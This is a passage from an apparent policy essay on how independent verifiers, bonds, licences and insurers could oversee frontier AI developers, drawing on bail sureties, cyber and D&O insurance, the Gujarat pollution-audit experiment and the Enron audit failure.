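| California SB 813 (failed) | Typically the developer, from accredited bodies | Typically the developer | Shield from tort claims |

(The entries marked "typically" follow Weil, who describes this as the usual arrangement in these proposals.)

In every row, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the schemes differ mainly in how much a good verdict is worth to the developer. In California it would have been worth a great deal, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier. A good report under the FRONTIER Act or the Illinois law brings no legal protection, although a developer could still show it to a jury as evidence of care. Accident victims could likewise point to a warning that the developer had ignored.

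Licensing is the other big difference. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three federal proposals and calls OpenAI's the weakest at separating the builder from the tester, because developers would hire their own auditors, who would not need a government license. Illinois also has developers hire their own auditors without requiring a license, though its independence rules partly compensate.

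If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. This might matter little to Illinois, since its law already lets developers comply by meeting federal rules that are at least as strict. But Illinois's auditors would presumably lose their mandate even where the state preferred its own rules.

### Immunity for the verifier

Under section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, if a model causes a catastrophe, nobody can sue the IVO that assessed it under federal or state law, as long as the IVO had a license at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct. The plaintiff has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed the rules cannot legally be found to have committed willful misconduct.

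Suppose an IVO carelessly skips a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons and approves the model, and 60 people then die in an attack that used it. Their families could sue the developer, but not the IVO unless they could prove it skipped the test willfully. If the model instead helped hackers destroy $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO even if it had hidden the danger on purpose. The fines in this part of the bill apply only to developers.

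A surety has to pay when its principal fails, even if the surety did nothing wrong, whereas an IVO would pay nothing even if its own carelessness had contributed to the disaster. The compliance auditor has an easier job but does not get this protection from liability.

The bill doesn't explain the immunity, but there is a good case for it, because firms might otherwise be unwilling to do the work. By the 1980s, as Ball recounts, American liability law had become so unpredictable that vaccine makers, airplane manufacturers and even day-care providers struggled to get insurance. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments. AI auditing is also a very young profession. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay in Illinois gives the field about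 a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires.

A single claim could also bankrupt a verifier. Suppose an IVO has $20 million in assets and a model it approved does $20 billion of harm. If a court assigned the IVO 1 percent of the blame, it would owe $200 million, ten times what it had. The victims would gain almost nothing from its bankruptcy, because its $20 million would cover only a tenth of a cent per dollar of harm. They would do far better to sue the developer, which built the model and has most of the money.

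Fear of lawsuits might also make the reports worse. If a verifier can be sued for missing a fault but not for raising a false alarm, it will list every weakness it can think of. With so many warnings, an official may not be able to tell which ones matter.

The first two arguments show that unlimited liability would be a bad idea, not that verifiers should have no liability. By Shavell's reasoning about people who can't pay for the harm they do, an IVO with $20 million would treat unlimited liability as a $20 million liability. A cap at that level would therefore keep nearly all of the incentive to be careful and give insurers a definite sum to price. The worry about defensive reports is more serious, but the bill already encourages such reports, because an IVO can save its license by showing that it warned about the problem and recommended adequate fixes. The need to recommend fixes discourages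 careless lists of problems but not long ones.

Hadfield and Clark give a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the law shielded credit rating agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them. The FRONTIER Act would put auditors under government oversight but would still shield them from liability.

A weakness of capped liability is that it applies only after someone suffers harm and proves in court that the verifier was careless. A bond could take effect earlier. To get a license, an IVO must submit a plan of the tests and methods it intends to use. The government could also require it to post a bond of perhaps $10 million, which it would lose if it skipped a planned test or left a known result out of a report. It would pay nothing for an honest judgment that turned out to be wrong, so it would have less reason to pad its reports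 with warnings.

The auditor's bond would be a fairly ordinary surety bond, like the license bonds that American states already require from many contractors and car dealers. The auditor would be the principal, the state would be the obligee, and an insurer could act as surety. The auditor would have to repay the insurer after a forfeiture, so it would still bear the whole loss as long as it could pay. The law would need to forbid the developer from reimbursing the auditor. Otherwise, the developer could buy a lenient report by promising to cover the loss.

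### Can losing a license replace losing money?

A license is worth the future profits that depend on it, so an IVO has something to lose even if nobody can sue it. Whether that is enough depends on how many clients the IVO has.

Say an IVO has three clients, each worth $25 million in future profits, so its license is worth $75 million. It finds a serious fault at one of them and expects to lose that client, and the $25 million, if it reports the fault. If it stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that the government finds out and revokes the license, which is an expected cost of $15 million. Silence costs less, so the IVO stays silent. It would report the fault only if the chance of revocation were above one-third.

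More generally, when an IVO's clients are equally valuable, deterring it from hiding a fault requires a chance of revocation greater than one divided by the number of clients. An accounting firm with a thousand clients would be foolish to risk its license for one of them. But probably fewer than ten companies would meet the threshold for "very large" developers. If five IVOs shared ten clients equally, an IVO would hide a fault unless it thought the chance of losing its license was above 50 percent. An IVO with only one client would lose all its business either way, so it would have nothing to gain from honesty except its reputation.

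If reporting a fault carries only a 20 percent chance of losing the client, the expected cost of reporting it falls to $5 million, and an IVO with three clients will report the fault if the chance of revocation is above about 7 percent. Rules that make it hard to dismiss a verifier therefore make the threat of revocation much more effective, as does a regulator that looks for hidden faults before anything goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to order an extra assessment at any time, partly to check an IVO's earlier findings.

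A bond could help in borderline cases. Suppose an IVO has three clients and is certain to be dismissed if it reports a fault. With a 30 percent chance of detection, staying silent has an expected cost of $22.5 million, slightly less than the cost of reporting. If the IVO would also lose a $10 million bond, the expected cost of silence rises to $25.5 million, and it reports the fault. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the bond would have to exceed $50 million, which would be hard for a small firm to provide. Checking IVOs more often would probably be cheaper than demanding bonds of that size.

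Revoking a verifier's license has some advantages over making it forfeit a bond. The government has nothing to collect, so it avoids most of the trouble courts have had with bail forfeitures. Revocation also forces a bad verifier to stop working, whereas one that only forfeits a bond can continue.

But the government may not be willing to revoke a license. A very large developer must have a licensed IVO, and if there are only two or three IVOs, revoking one license could leave several developers without a verifier and overload the remaining IVOs. Pinellas County didn't stop bail sureties with unpaid judgments from writing new bonds, even though they would probably have been easier to replace than an IVO. A partial penalty such as a forfeited bond is easier to impose because it doesn't force a firm to close. Revocation also means little to a firm that already plans to leave the market, or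 to partners who expect to start again under another name, as some bail agents have done. Forfeiting a bond would still cost them something if the money had already been set aside.

It may also be hard to show that an IVO deserves to lose its license. Under the bill, a model is safe enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm has an expected harm of $10 billion, so on a simple reading it passes. If the disaster then happens, the IVO can say it knew about the risk and correctly judged it acceptable. It would be much easier to prove that the IVO had skipped a test it had promised to run, which is another reason to base penalties on the IVO's own plan.

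### A stake in profits and a stake in compliance

The usual objection to giving auditors a financial stake is that it would compromise their independence. That is true of a stake in the client's profits. An auditor with $100 million of a developer's shares would lose $5 million if its report delayed a launch and the share price fell by 5 percent. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act rightly forbid such interests in their compliance audits.

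A stake in the client's compliance is different, because the auditor gains when the developer follows the rules. An auditor that had guaranteed a developer's safety tests would want the developer to run them even if this delayed a launch. A broad reading of the ban on "a financial interest in the other" might still cover such a guarantee, so legislators would have to explicitly allow it.

Even this stake, which gives the auditor a reason to prevent breaches, can give it a reason to hide one that has already happened. Suppose the auditor has promised to pay $10 million if its client skips a required test, and then learns that the client has skipped one. If the auditor reports this, it loses $10 million. If it says nothing and there is a 20 percent chance that someone else finds out, its expected loss is $2 million. An ordinary surety has the same temptation, but the state doesn't rely on it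 to report breaches.

The law could release the auditor from payment for any breach it reported promptly, much as the FRONTIER Act lets an IVO keep its license if it gave a proper warning. An auditor that stayed silent would still face an expected loss of $2 million, while one that reported the breach would risk only losing the client. But the auditor would have less reason to prevent breaches, because it could avoid payment by reporting them afterwards. It would probably be better for an insurer to guarantee that the developer will follow its safety rules, and for the auditor to guarantee only that its own reports are honest and complete.

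## The case against relying on private guarantors

American companies have bought insurance against shareholder lawsuits since the 1960s and against hacking since the early 2000s. Insurers in both markets lose money when their customers are careless, and advocates of insuring AI developers are counting on the same incentive. Yet researchers found that these insurers mostly asked questions before selling a policy and did little to make the customer safer afterwards.

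### Why insurers leave risks alone

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue take the hopeful view that insurers reduce harm in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. They point out that government regulators have no special knowledge of the conduct they regulate and aren't paid based on results. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, are much more doubtful of this view, which they call the "regulation thesis".

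Trout recounts the objection that competition takes away an insurer's reward for preventing losses. Suppose an insurer covers ten AI developers and spends $15 million working out how to stop a common kind of failure. The fix saves $1 million a year in expected claims on each policy, or $10 million in all, so it should pay for itself in eighteen months. But the policies last only a year, and at renewal, rivals that spent nothing on research can offer the same ten companies, which are now safer, a lower premium. The insurer has to match them or lose the customers. It keeps only the first year's $10 million in savings, which leaves it $5 million worse off than if it had done no research.

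Competition also makes insurers less demanding. An insurer that insists on a long inspection may lose the sale to one that only requires a form, especially in a soft market, when insurers cut prices to win customers. An insurer that gives serious safety advice can also be liable if it advises badly.

Abraham and Schwarcz discount the deductible, one of insurers' standard tools. A developer that must pay the first $50 million of any loss has a reason to prevent it, but only because that part of the loss is uninsured. Trout calls this argument misleading because even small deductibles can change behavior a lot. That is a good reason to include deductibles in a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy makes anyone safer than having no insurance, since an uninsured developer would also have to pay the first $50 million.

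Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, go further and argue that insurers as a group can profit from danger. When cyber insurers pay ransoms, the money funds more hacking, which raises demand for insurance. Insurers don't always act this way; American car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Requiring AI developers to buy insurance would also weaken insurers' motive to let risks grow, because developers would have to stay insured however safe they became. A safer industry would presumably pay lower premiums, though.

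Trout proposes a single insurer for the whole industry to solve the problem of copying. In the example, a mutual that covered all ten developers would have no rivals to undercut it, so the $15 million would be well spent. Trout cites Gebhard Kirchgässner's work on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers put more into preventing losses. But Kirchgässner wrote about a public monopoly, so the Swiss case supports government provision at least as well as it supports a private mutual.

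### The cyber insurance record

Schwarcz has since made the case about AI with Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, and their main evidence is cyber insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces the market to a 2002 California law that made companies disclose breaches of personal data. Once people knew that a company had lost their data, they could sue. In a 2015 survey, a breached company's legal costs averaged $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims. Insurers began to cover these costs and later added other threats, such as ransomware.

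In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make this market grow. The government hoped insurers would make computers safer, as they had made buildings safer with smoke detectors and sprinklers. Insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Weil and Trout hope for something similar from AI insurers.

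The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers never worked out which defenses deserved a discount. They sent applicants long questionnaires about encryption, software updates and plans for responding to an attack. They sometimes required particular controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully say it used this but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers seldom tested the systems, partly because brokers and customers wanted light checks and could take their business elsewhere, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

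Cyber insurers also lacked data. The law didn't require companies to report most kinds of attack, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Hackers changed their methods, so insurers couldn't rely on old claims to predict new ones. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers' own claims records had gaps too, because the lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place. Insurers therefore paid for investigations that could have shown them which safeguards worked, but didn't get that information. CSIS likewise finds that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers told it.

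Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their risks fairly well. The usual measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, which insurers typically aim to keep between 40 and 60 percent. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4 percent. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then returned to its earlier level. Trout blames the rise on the pandemic, which sent office workers home to less secure computers.

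These figures show that cyber insurance is a sound business, but an insurer can collect the right amount in total premiums without rewarding customers for being careful. Suppose two companies have the same revenue, and a breach would cost either of them $10 million. One has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year and the other 5 percent, so their expected annual losses are $100,000 and $500,000. An insurer that charges each of them $300,000 a year collects exactly enough to cover both, leaving aside its own costs. The careless company could cut its expected losses by $400,000 a year and save nothing on its premium. Trout accepts that a good loss ratio is weak evidence that insurers price individual customers accurately, and adds that extensive exclusions helped keep cyber insurance profitable.

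Like the nuclear estimates, Trout's other case studies suggest that insurers can price a disaster once they have thought of it, but a life insurer that prices a pandemic correctly does nothing to prevent one. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, whereas insurers that covered businesses for lost income hadn't foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

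A better reply is that insurers can set conditions even when they can't adjust prices. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard, and Trout notes that some now refuse cover without it. This success shows that underwriting can tighten after a weak start. But multi-factor authentication was a known measure that insurers only had to insist on. Schwarcz and Wolff say there is little agreement on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming.

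Schwarcz and Wolff expect the other problems to be at least as bad with AI. Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. If a hacker uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that a model was involved. Few insurers employ people who can examine a model. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide.

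Insurers might do some good by requiring access controls on AI systems. In a 2025 IBM survey, 97 percent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application had no such controls. The figure has been cited as a sign of how insecure AI is, but it would be more informative alongside the share of unbreached companies that also lacked them. Trout says that even a crude premium based on the scale of a developer's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast, which matters if the main danger is a race to deploy models.

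### Insuring directors and officers

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, usually for misleading investors. Nearly all American public companies buy it. In the mid-2000s, a public company had roughly a 2 percent chance of facing a shareholder class action each year, and the average settlement in 2005 was more than $24 million. An insurer exposed to settlements that large has a financial reason to care how its customers are run.

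Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that insurers didn't monitor how companies were run while a policy was in force or control the cost of defending claims afterwards. They attribute this partly to a conflict of interest within the insured company. Executives choose the insurance and have selfish reasons for buying it, while the shareholders, who would gain from a strict monitor, don't negotiate the policy. AI developers have a similar problem, because the people who choose the insurer may also want to launch a model quickly.

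A companion article, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith 2007), is more favorable to insurers. It draws on 41 long interviews, held between late 2004 and early 2006, with 21 underwriters from 14 companies, six brokers, four corporate risk managers, four people who handled claims, three actuaries and three lawyers. Baker and Griffith started with names from leaders of the underwriters' professional society, then followed up interviewees' suggestions. They acknowledge that the sample wasn't random, and people in a trade may describe it flatteringly. But two insurers, AIG and Chubb, wrote more than half of the primary insurance, so a few dozen well-placed people could know most of the market.

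The interviewees said that underwriters looked closely at how each company was run, especially its "culture" and "character", and tried to charge badly run companies more. The two researchers' later book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, reached a gloomier conclusion. *Failed Governance* (2018), a commentary on the book, says the book found that premiums didn't vary with risk. The D&O Diary, a blog about this kind of insurance, describes the differences in price as too small to change how companies behave. Underwriters may well have tried to judge character and still had little effect on anyone's conduct.

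*Changing Guards* (Verstein, 2022) offers another explanation for why insurers ignore bad management, which is that they expect to recover their losses from the same customer later. An insurer that pays a $30 million settlement can charge the company an extra $6 million a year and, if the company stays, get all its money back in five years. This works like the indemnity in a surety bond, and it leaves the insurer with almost no stake. The higher premiums do give the company a reason to behave, but in D&O insurance they come out of the shareholders' money, not that of the executives who misled them.

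Verstein would make companies change insurers regularly, so that each insurer had to make its money within a fixed term. Frontier developers couldn't do this if a single mutual insured them all, and the mutual could always recover a loss through later premiums. Those premiums would at least make the developer pay for its own carelessness, as long as the accident hadn't ruined it.

There are signs that D&O insurers can become more active. Miazad (2024) concludes from industry interviews that these insurers are beginning to monitor how companies deal with climate change, because it threatens the insurance industry's survival. That fits Trout's view that insurers put more effort into big risks, though an AI catastrophe would worry only insurers that hadn't excluded it from their policies.

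### A few very large customers

The best reply to the skeptics is that frontier AI would be a very different market from cyber insurance, which serves many ordinary businesses. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the maximum payout, or $5,000 to $50,000 a year on a $10 million policy. That wouldn't pay for a thorough inspection of a large company's computers, so the insurer can afford little more than a questionnaire. The $2 billion policy that Trout proposes for each frontier developer might bring in $200 million a year, so the insurer could hire a team of specialists for each developer with a small fraction of the premium.

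American Nuclear Insurers, a joint body set up by private insurers, shows what such an insurer might look like. It has a monopoly on some of the cover that the law requires of nuclear power plants. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adds surcharges based on what the inspectors find. Its ratings tend to agree with the reports of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's inspectorate, and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. It could have copied the commission's findings, but the private index would have been harder to copy. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

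D&O insurance is evidence against this reply, because insurers there did little monitoring even though their customers were large and the market was concentrated. Big companies typically had D&O cover of more than $100 million, about the level at which insurers told Trout that a policy gets special attention. Several insurers often share a policy of that size, which reduces what each stands to lose, and $2 billion is much more than $100 million. Still, large policies alone don't seem to be enough. The nuclear insurer also had a monopoly, customers who were legally required to keep buying cover, and engineers who understood the technology well. A government could give an AI insurer the monopoly and the legal requirement.

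### Would public supervisors do better?

Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to make rules before harm occurs, requiring companies to report AI incidents and carry out early audits and tests. They regret that the United States waited for insurers to collect data on cyberattacks. Congress didn't pass a broad reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting and twenty years after California's law on data breaches. Trout agrees that private regulation might crowd out public regulation in this way, but thinks the two can also help each other. The threat of government action can keep private bodies strict, and insurers can try out rules that the government later makes compulsory.

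The case for public reporting is strong, whatever else a government does. An insurer learns only about its own customers and may prefer not to write down what it learns. A state can demand reports from every developer, and the better data would also help insurers set prices.

The case for public supervision of safety itself is less clear. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators would have many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but the maximum penalty they report, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, is $1 million, which would be trivial for a frontier developer.

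A state inspector has no customers to lose, and so lacks a private guarantor's most obvious reason to hide a fault. But the inspector also loses no money after a disaster, so the financial stake in the earlier formula is zero. Good supervision then has to rely on professional pride, career prospects and pressure from politicians and the public. Developers can influence some of these, because an inspector may hope to work for one later and politicians may want developers' support.

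Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 experts on American AI policy how the industry might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. Seventeen interviews can show how informed people think influence works, but not how much of it there is. Control of information may be the hardest problem for a public inspectorate, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The paper's remedies include more technical expertise in government and independent funding for the field.

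Private guarantors depend on the same government as public supervisors, so the fact that public supervisors can be captured too is only a weak argument for guarantors. In bail, judges, clerks and legislators excused sureties from paying, which gave sureties less reason to watch defendants. A legislature friendly to AI developers could similarly set a small bond, grant immunity from lawsuits or leave a regulator without staff. Liability insurance is somewhat better protected than a bond, because victims can sue without waiting for an official to act. Nuclear power has both public and private inspectors, so one may report a fault that the other misses or prefers to ignore.

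## Does a guarantor chosen and paid by the developer stay independent?

An English defendant who agrees to repay his bail surety commits a crime, and so does the surety. The courts treated such agreements as criminal at least as early as *R v Porter* in 1910. According to *Criminal Law Offences relating to the Administration of Justice* (1975), by the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, the courts found it "difficult to conceive any act more likely" to cause public mischief. A surety who will be repaid feels less responsible for the defendant, and that makes it easier for the defendant to flee. Prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone wanted the defendant to flee.

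A House of Lords decision in 1974 cast some doubt on that last point, and Parliament put the offense into statute in section 9 of the Bail Act 1976. The section covers agreements to indemnify a surety made before or after he signs, and applies even if he never signs. It covers repayment in "money's worth" as well as money, and promises by anybody, not just the defendant. The maximum sentence is 12 months in prison. A mother who wants to help her son therefore can't promise to repay his surety. She would have to stand surety herself, which would give the court a surety with good reason to watch him.

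### Repaying the surety in America

American courts once took a similar view. In *United States v. Simmons*, in 1891, a federal judge set bail at $50,000 for a man convicted of helping a bank president to embezzle. The judge refused the two sureties the man offered, because he and four other people had promised to cover their losses. Courts wouldn't enforce such a promise, but by accepting it the sureties had tried to remove any reason they had to keep watch on him. In *United States v. Lee*, a 1909 case about indemnified sureties, one proposed surety said he would make no effort to produce the accused if he fled.

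Justice Holmes rejected most of this in the US Supreme Court's *Leary v. United States* (1912). Leary had signed a $40,000 bail bond for Greene, who was accused of defrauding the government, on the understanding that some of Greene's railroad stock would cover any loss. Greene failed to appear. The government won judgment on the bond against Leary's estate and also claimed the stock, which it said Greene had bought with the stolen money. A lower court thought the indemnity was void because it was against public policy. Holmes replied that this objection rested "rather on tradition than on substantial realities of the present day." He considered the surety's interest purely financial and saw no reason for the government to care who finally bore the loss.

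It did have a reason in this case. In *United States v. Leary* (1917), the US Supreme Court held that the surety's claim to the stock came ahead of the government's, even if Greene had bought the stock with the proceeds of the fraud. The surety's estate could therefore recover its loss on the bond from property that the government might otherwise have taken back.

Williston makes the best argument for the American rule in *The Law Of Contracts*. The English rule preserves the surety's personal responsibility, but that makes little sense in a state that lets defendants deposit cash, because the state already accepts the defendant's own money as good enough. Bondsmen now take all the security they can get. *Premium Injustice* describes a defendant named Campbell, who put up his home as collateral and whose wife, mother and mother-in-law co-signed. When he was back in jail on other charges and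 couldn't keep up the installments on the bondsman's fee, the company, by his account, began harassing the co-signers for the money.

Each rule has some merit. The American figures on court attendance suggest that a bond can work well even when the defendant's family has promised to repay the bondsman, since the family then does much of the watching. An AI developer has no family to do this. Indemnity from the developer does little harm if the state wants a surety only to guarantee payment and the developer can pay. But as the English judges said, indemnity removes much of the surety's reason to watch, which matters if the state wants someone outside the company to monitor it.

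A ban on indemnity for AI sureties would have to be as broad as the English one, because a developer could repay its surety indirectly. It could agree to pay twice the usual rate for next year's premium, or give the surety a generous contract for some other service. Directors' and officers' insurers that expect to recover a claim through later premiums are already repaid in money's worth without a signed indemnity.

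### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The hope of future business can weaken a guarantor just as much, and the best evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

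They took 473 factories and randomly moved about half of them to a new system, which made four changes:

- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was drawn at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the factories and repeated about a fifth of the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
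- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't.

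The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This is a modest change, enough to move a factory from the middle of the range to a position cleaner than about 58 percent of its peers. The researchers had only made the reporting more honest, without changing anything inside the factories, and a regulator with the power to punish polluters was reading the reports.

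It is hard to tell which of the four changes made the auditors honest, because the changes came as a package. The reason may be that the factory could no longer dismiss them, that they feared the back-checks, or that they could afford to do the job properly for the first time. The accuracy bonus arrived a year after the rest, so the two years can be compared, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn how often the engineers came back. Proposals for AI often borrow one of these changes, such as pooled funding, and the experiment can't show that one would be enough.

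The Gujarat auditors never had to pay for the harm a polluting factory did, so the trial is good evidence for supporters of licensed auditors, who think a verifier can be trustworthy without standing surety. It is less encouraging about letting the developer hire the auditor. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also far simpler than judging whether a model is safe. A second engineer can repeat the measurement and expose a false one, but two honest experts might disagree about a model's safety.

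### When reputation wasn't enough

Auditors often reply that their reputation is worth more to them than any client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, counter with the case of Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue. A firm with thousands of clients loses far more if it loses its license than if it loses one client's fees. On that reasoning, Andersen should never have taken such a risk for Enron, and it did lose nearly everything when Enron collapsed. Most likely, the firm as a whole never weighed the risk. The partners who handled Enron's account did, and Enron was a large part of their careers. A penalty on the firm may do little to restrain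 an employee who gains personally from keeping the client happy.

AI evaluators could have a worse version of the same problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some people who assess frontier models may come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope that AI companies will hire them later. Even a conscientious organization could therefore send an assessor who has a large personal stake in the developer's success.

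Credit ratings are a second warning, because companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion of its mortgage securities could take the next deal to another. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for Congress, Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. Part of that failure came from bad forecasts of house prices rather than from who paid the agencies. But the big agencies stayed dominant afterwards, because investors had few alternatives. If there are only a handful of AI evaluators, they might also keep their standing after serious mistakes.

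### Would an insurer be more independent?

Weil objects to IVOs because developers would typically choose and pay them, but developers would choose and pay their insurers too. Insurers do have the advantage of risking their own capital, but competition for customers can undermine that advantage even if everyone is honest.

Suppose five insurers bid to sell a developer a $500 million policy, and the true chance of a full claim is 4 percent a year. Nobody knows this, and the insurers' honest estimates are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 percent, which average 4 percent. Each insurer adds $5 million for costs and profit to its expected claims, so the most optimistic one offers a price of $10 million and the next cheapest asks $20 million. The developer takes the cheapest offer, which usually comes from the insurer that most underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse.

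That mistake could stay hidden for a long time. The insurer has an 82 percent chance of going five years without a claim while collecting $50 million in premiums. Its expected claims over those years are $100 million, but the people who sold the policy may have earned five bonuses and moved on. Meanwhile, the premium misleads the developer about how safe it is. An optimistic insurer can make this mistake sincerely, unlike an auditor that shades its opinion to please a client.

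The insurer's owners would lose up to $500 million if the disaster happened, much more than an auditor's owners normally would, so they have good reason to question a policy that looks too cheap. The regulators who check whether insurers can pay their claims have good reason to question it too. They worry mainly about prices that are too low, and letting the developer choose its insurer encourages such prices. But these regulators usually judge prices against past claims, and frontier AI has had no catastrophic ones. And because their concern is whether the insurer can pay, they would accept a dangerous developer whose insurer charged enough.

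Reinsurers, which insure insurers, add another check. An insurer that wants to sell a very large policy usually has to pass most of the risk on to them, and they can refuse. The developer doesn't choose them, at least not directly. But passing on the risk also reduces the insurer's own stake. Suppose the optimistic insurer keeps a tenth of the risk on the $500 million policy and sends $9 million of the $10 million premium to reinsurers, who return a quarter of that as commission. The insurer then keeps $3.25 million, and its share of a full claim falls from $500 million to $50 million.

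| | Premium kept, after commission | Expected claims | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $3.25 million | $2 million | $1.25 million profit |
| Reinsurers | $6.75 million | $18 million | $11.25 million loss |
| Together | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million loss |

The policy is a bad bargain overall, but the insurer that deals with the developer still expects to profit from it. The state is then relying on the reinsurers to be skeptical. They may well be, since they would bear most of the loss, but they know less about the developer. Requiring the insurer to keep a larger share of the policy would help. If it had to keep half on the same terms, it would get $5 million of premium and $1.25 million of commission against $10 million of expected claims, and would have good reason to recheck its estimate.

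A captive insurer is owned by the developer, so it is not independent and resembles a fully indemnified surety. Williston's point about cash bail applies here. If the captive's assets are set aside where the developer can't touch them, they are a deposit that is useful to victims, but the state should not count them as independent oversight of the company. A captive that buys reinsurance is a little different, because the reinsurer is an outsider with money at stake.

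An insurer with a lot to lose is less likely than an auditor to hide a serious fault it finds. But the developer may be just as likely to have chosen the insurer because it failed to find one.

### An auditor who works for the insurer

Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed combining the two roles after Enron. Under his plan, known as financial statement insurance, a company would buy cover for the losses its shareholders suffer if its accounts are wrong. The insurer would have someone review the company's accounting, then quote a premium and a maximum payout. The company would publish both, so investors could see how much an insurer would cover and at what price. The insurer would then hire and pay the auditor, and the agreed cover would take effect only if the auditor signed off on the accounts.

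The plan fixes the main fault in ordinary auditing, which is that the auditor answers to managers who want a clean report, as Andersen's partners did. Under the plan, the insurer hires the auditor and has to pay if the report is wrong. Publishing the price also makes it harder to profit from buying weak cover, because a company that bought a small policy or paid an unusually high premium would have to explain this to its investors.

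If the insurer hires the auditor, the developer still chooses the insurer, so the winner's curse applies to that choice instead. The insurer also has no financial stake in losses above its maximum payout, just as a surety has none above the bond amount. And like the cyber insurers whose lawyers kept damaging findings hidden, it may not want a written record that could help victims in court.

No country seems to have adopted Ronen's plan, and no experiment like the one in Gujarat has tested it. The lack of adoption is not very surprising, since managers had no reason to volunteer for a stricter auditor and accounting firms had no reason to ask to work for insurers instead. An AI version would probably need a law requiring the insurance.

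The idea still suits frontier AI rather well, because insurers employ few people who can examine a model, and evaluators can't pay for catastrophes. An insurer could hire a specialist evaluator, which the developer couldn't dismiss without changing insurers. The law would have to require the evaluator to send its findings to the government as well as the insurer. Otherwise the public would depend on an insurer to pass on bad news about its own customer.

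### Who pays AI evaluators now

Philanthropists have paid for much of the independent evaluation of frontier models. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous newsletter article, traces a large share of AI safety funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The article's examples are more useful than its estimate of that share, which deserves some caution because the article's totals contradict each other.

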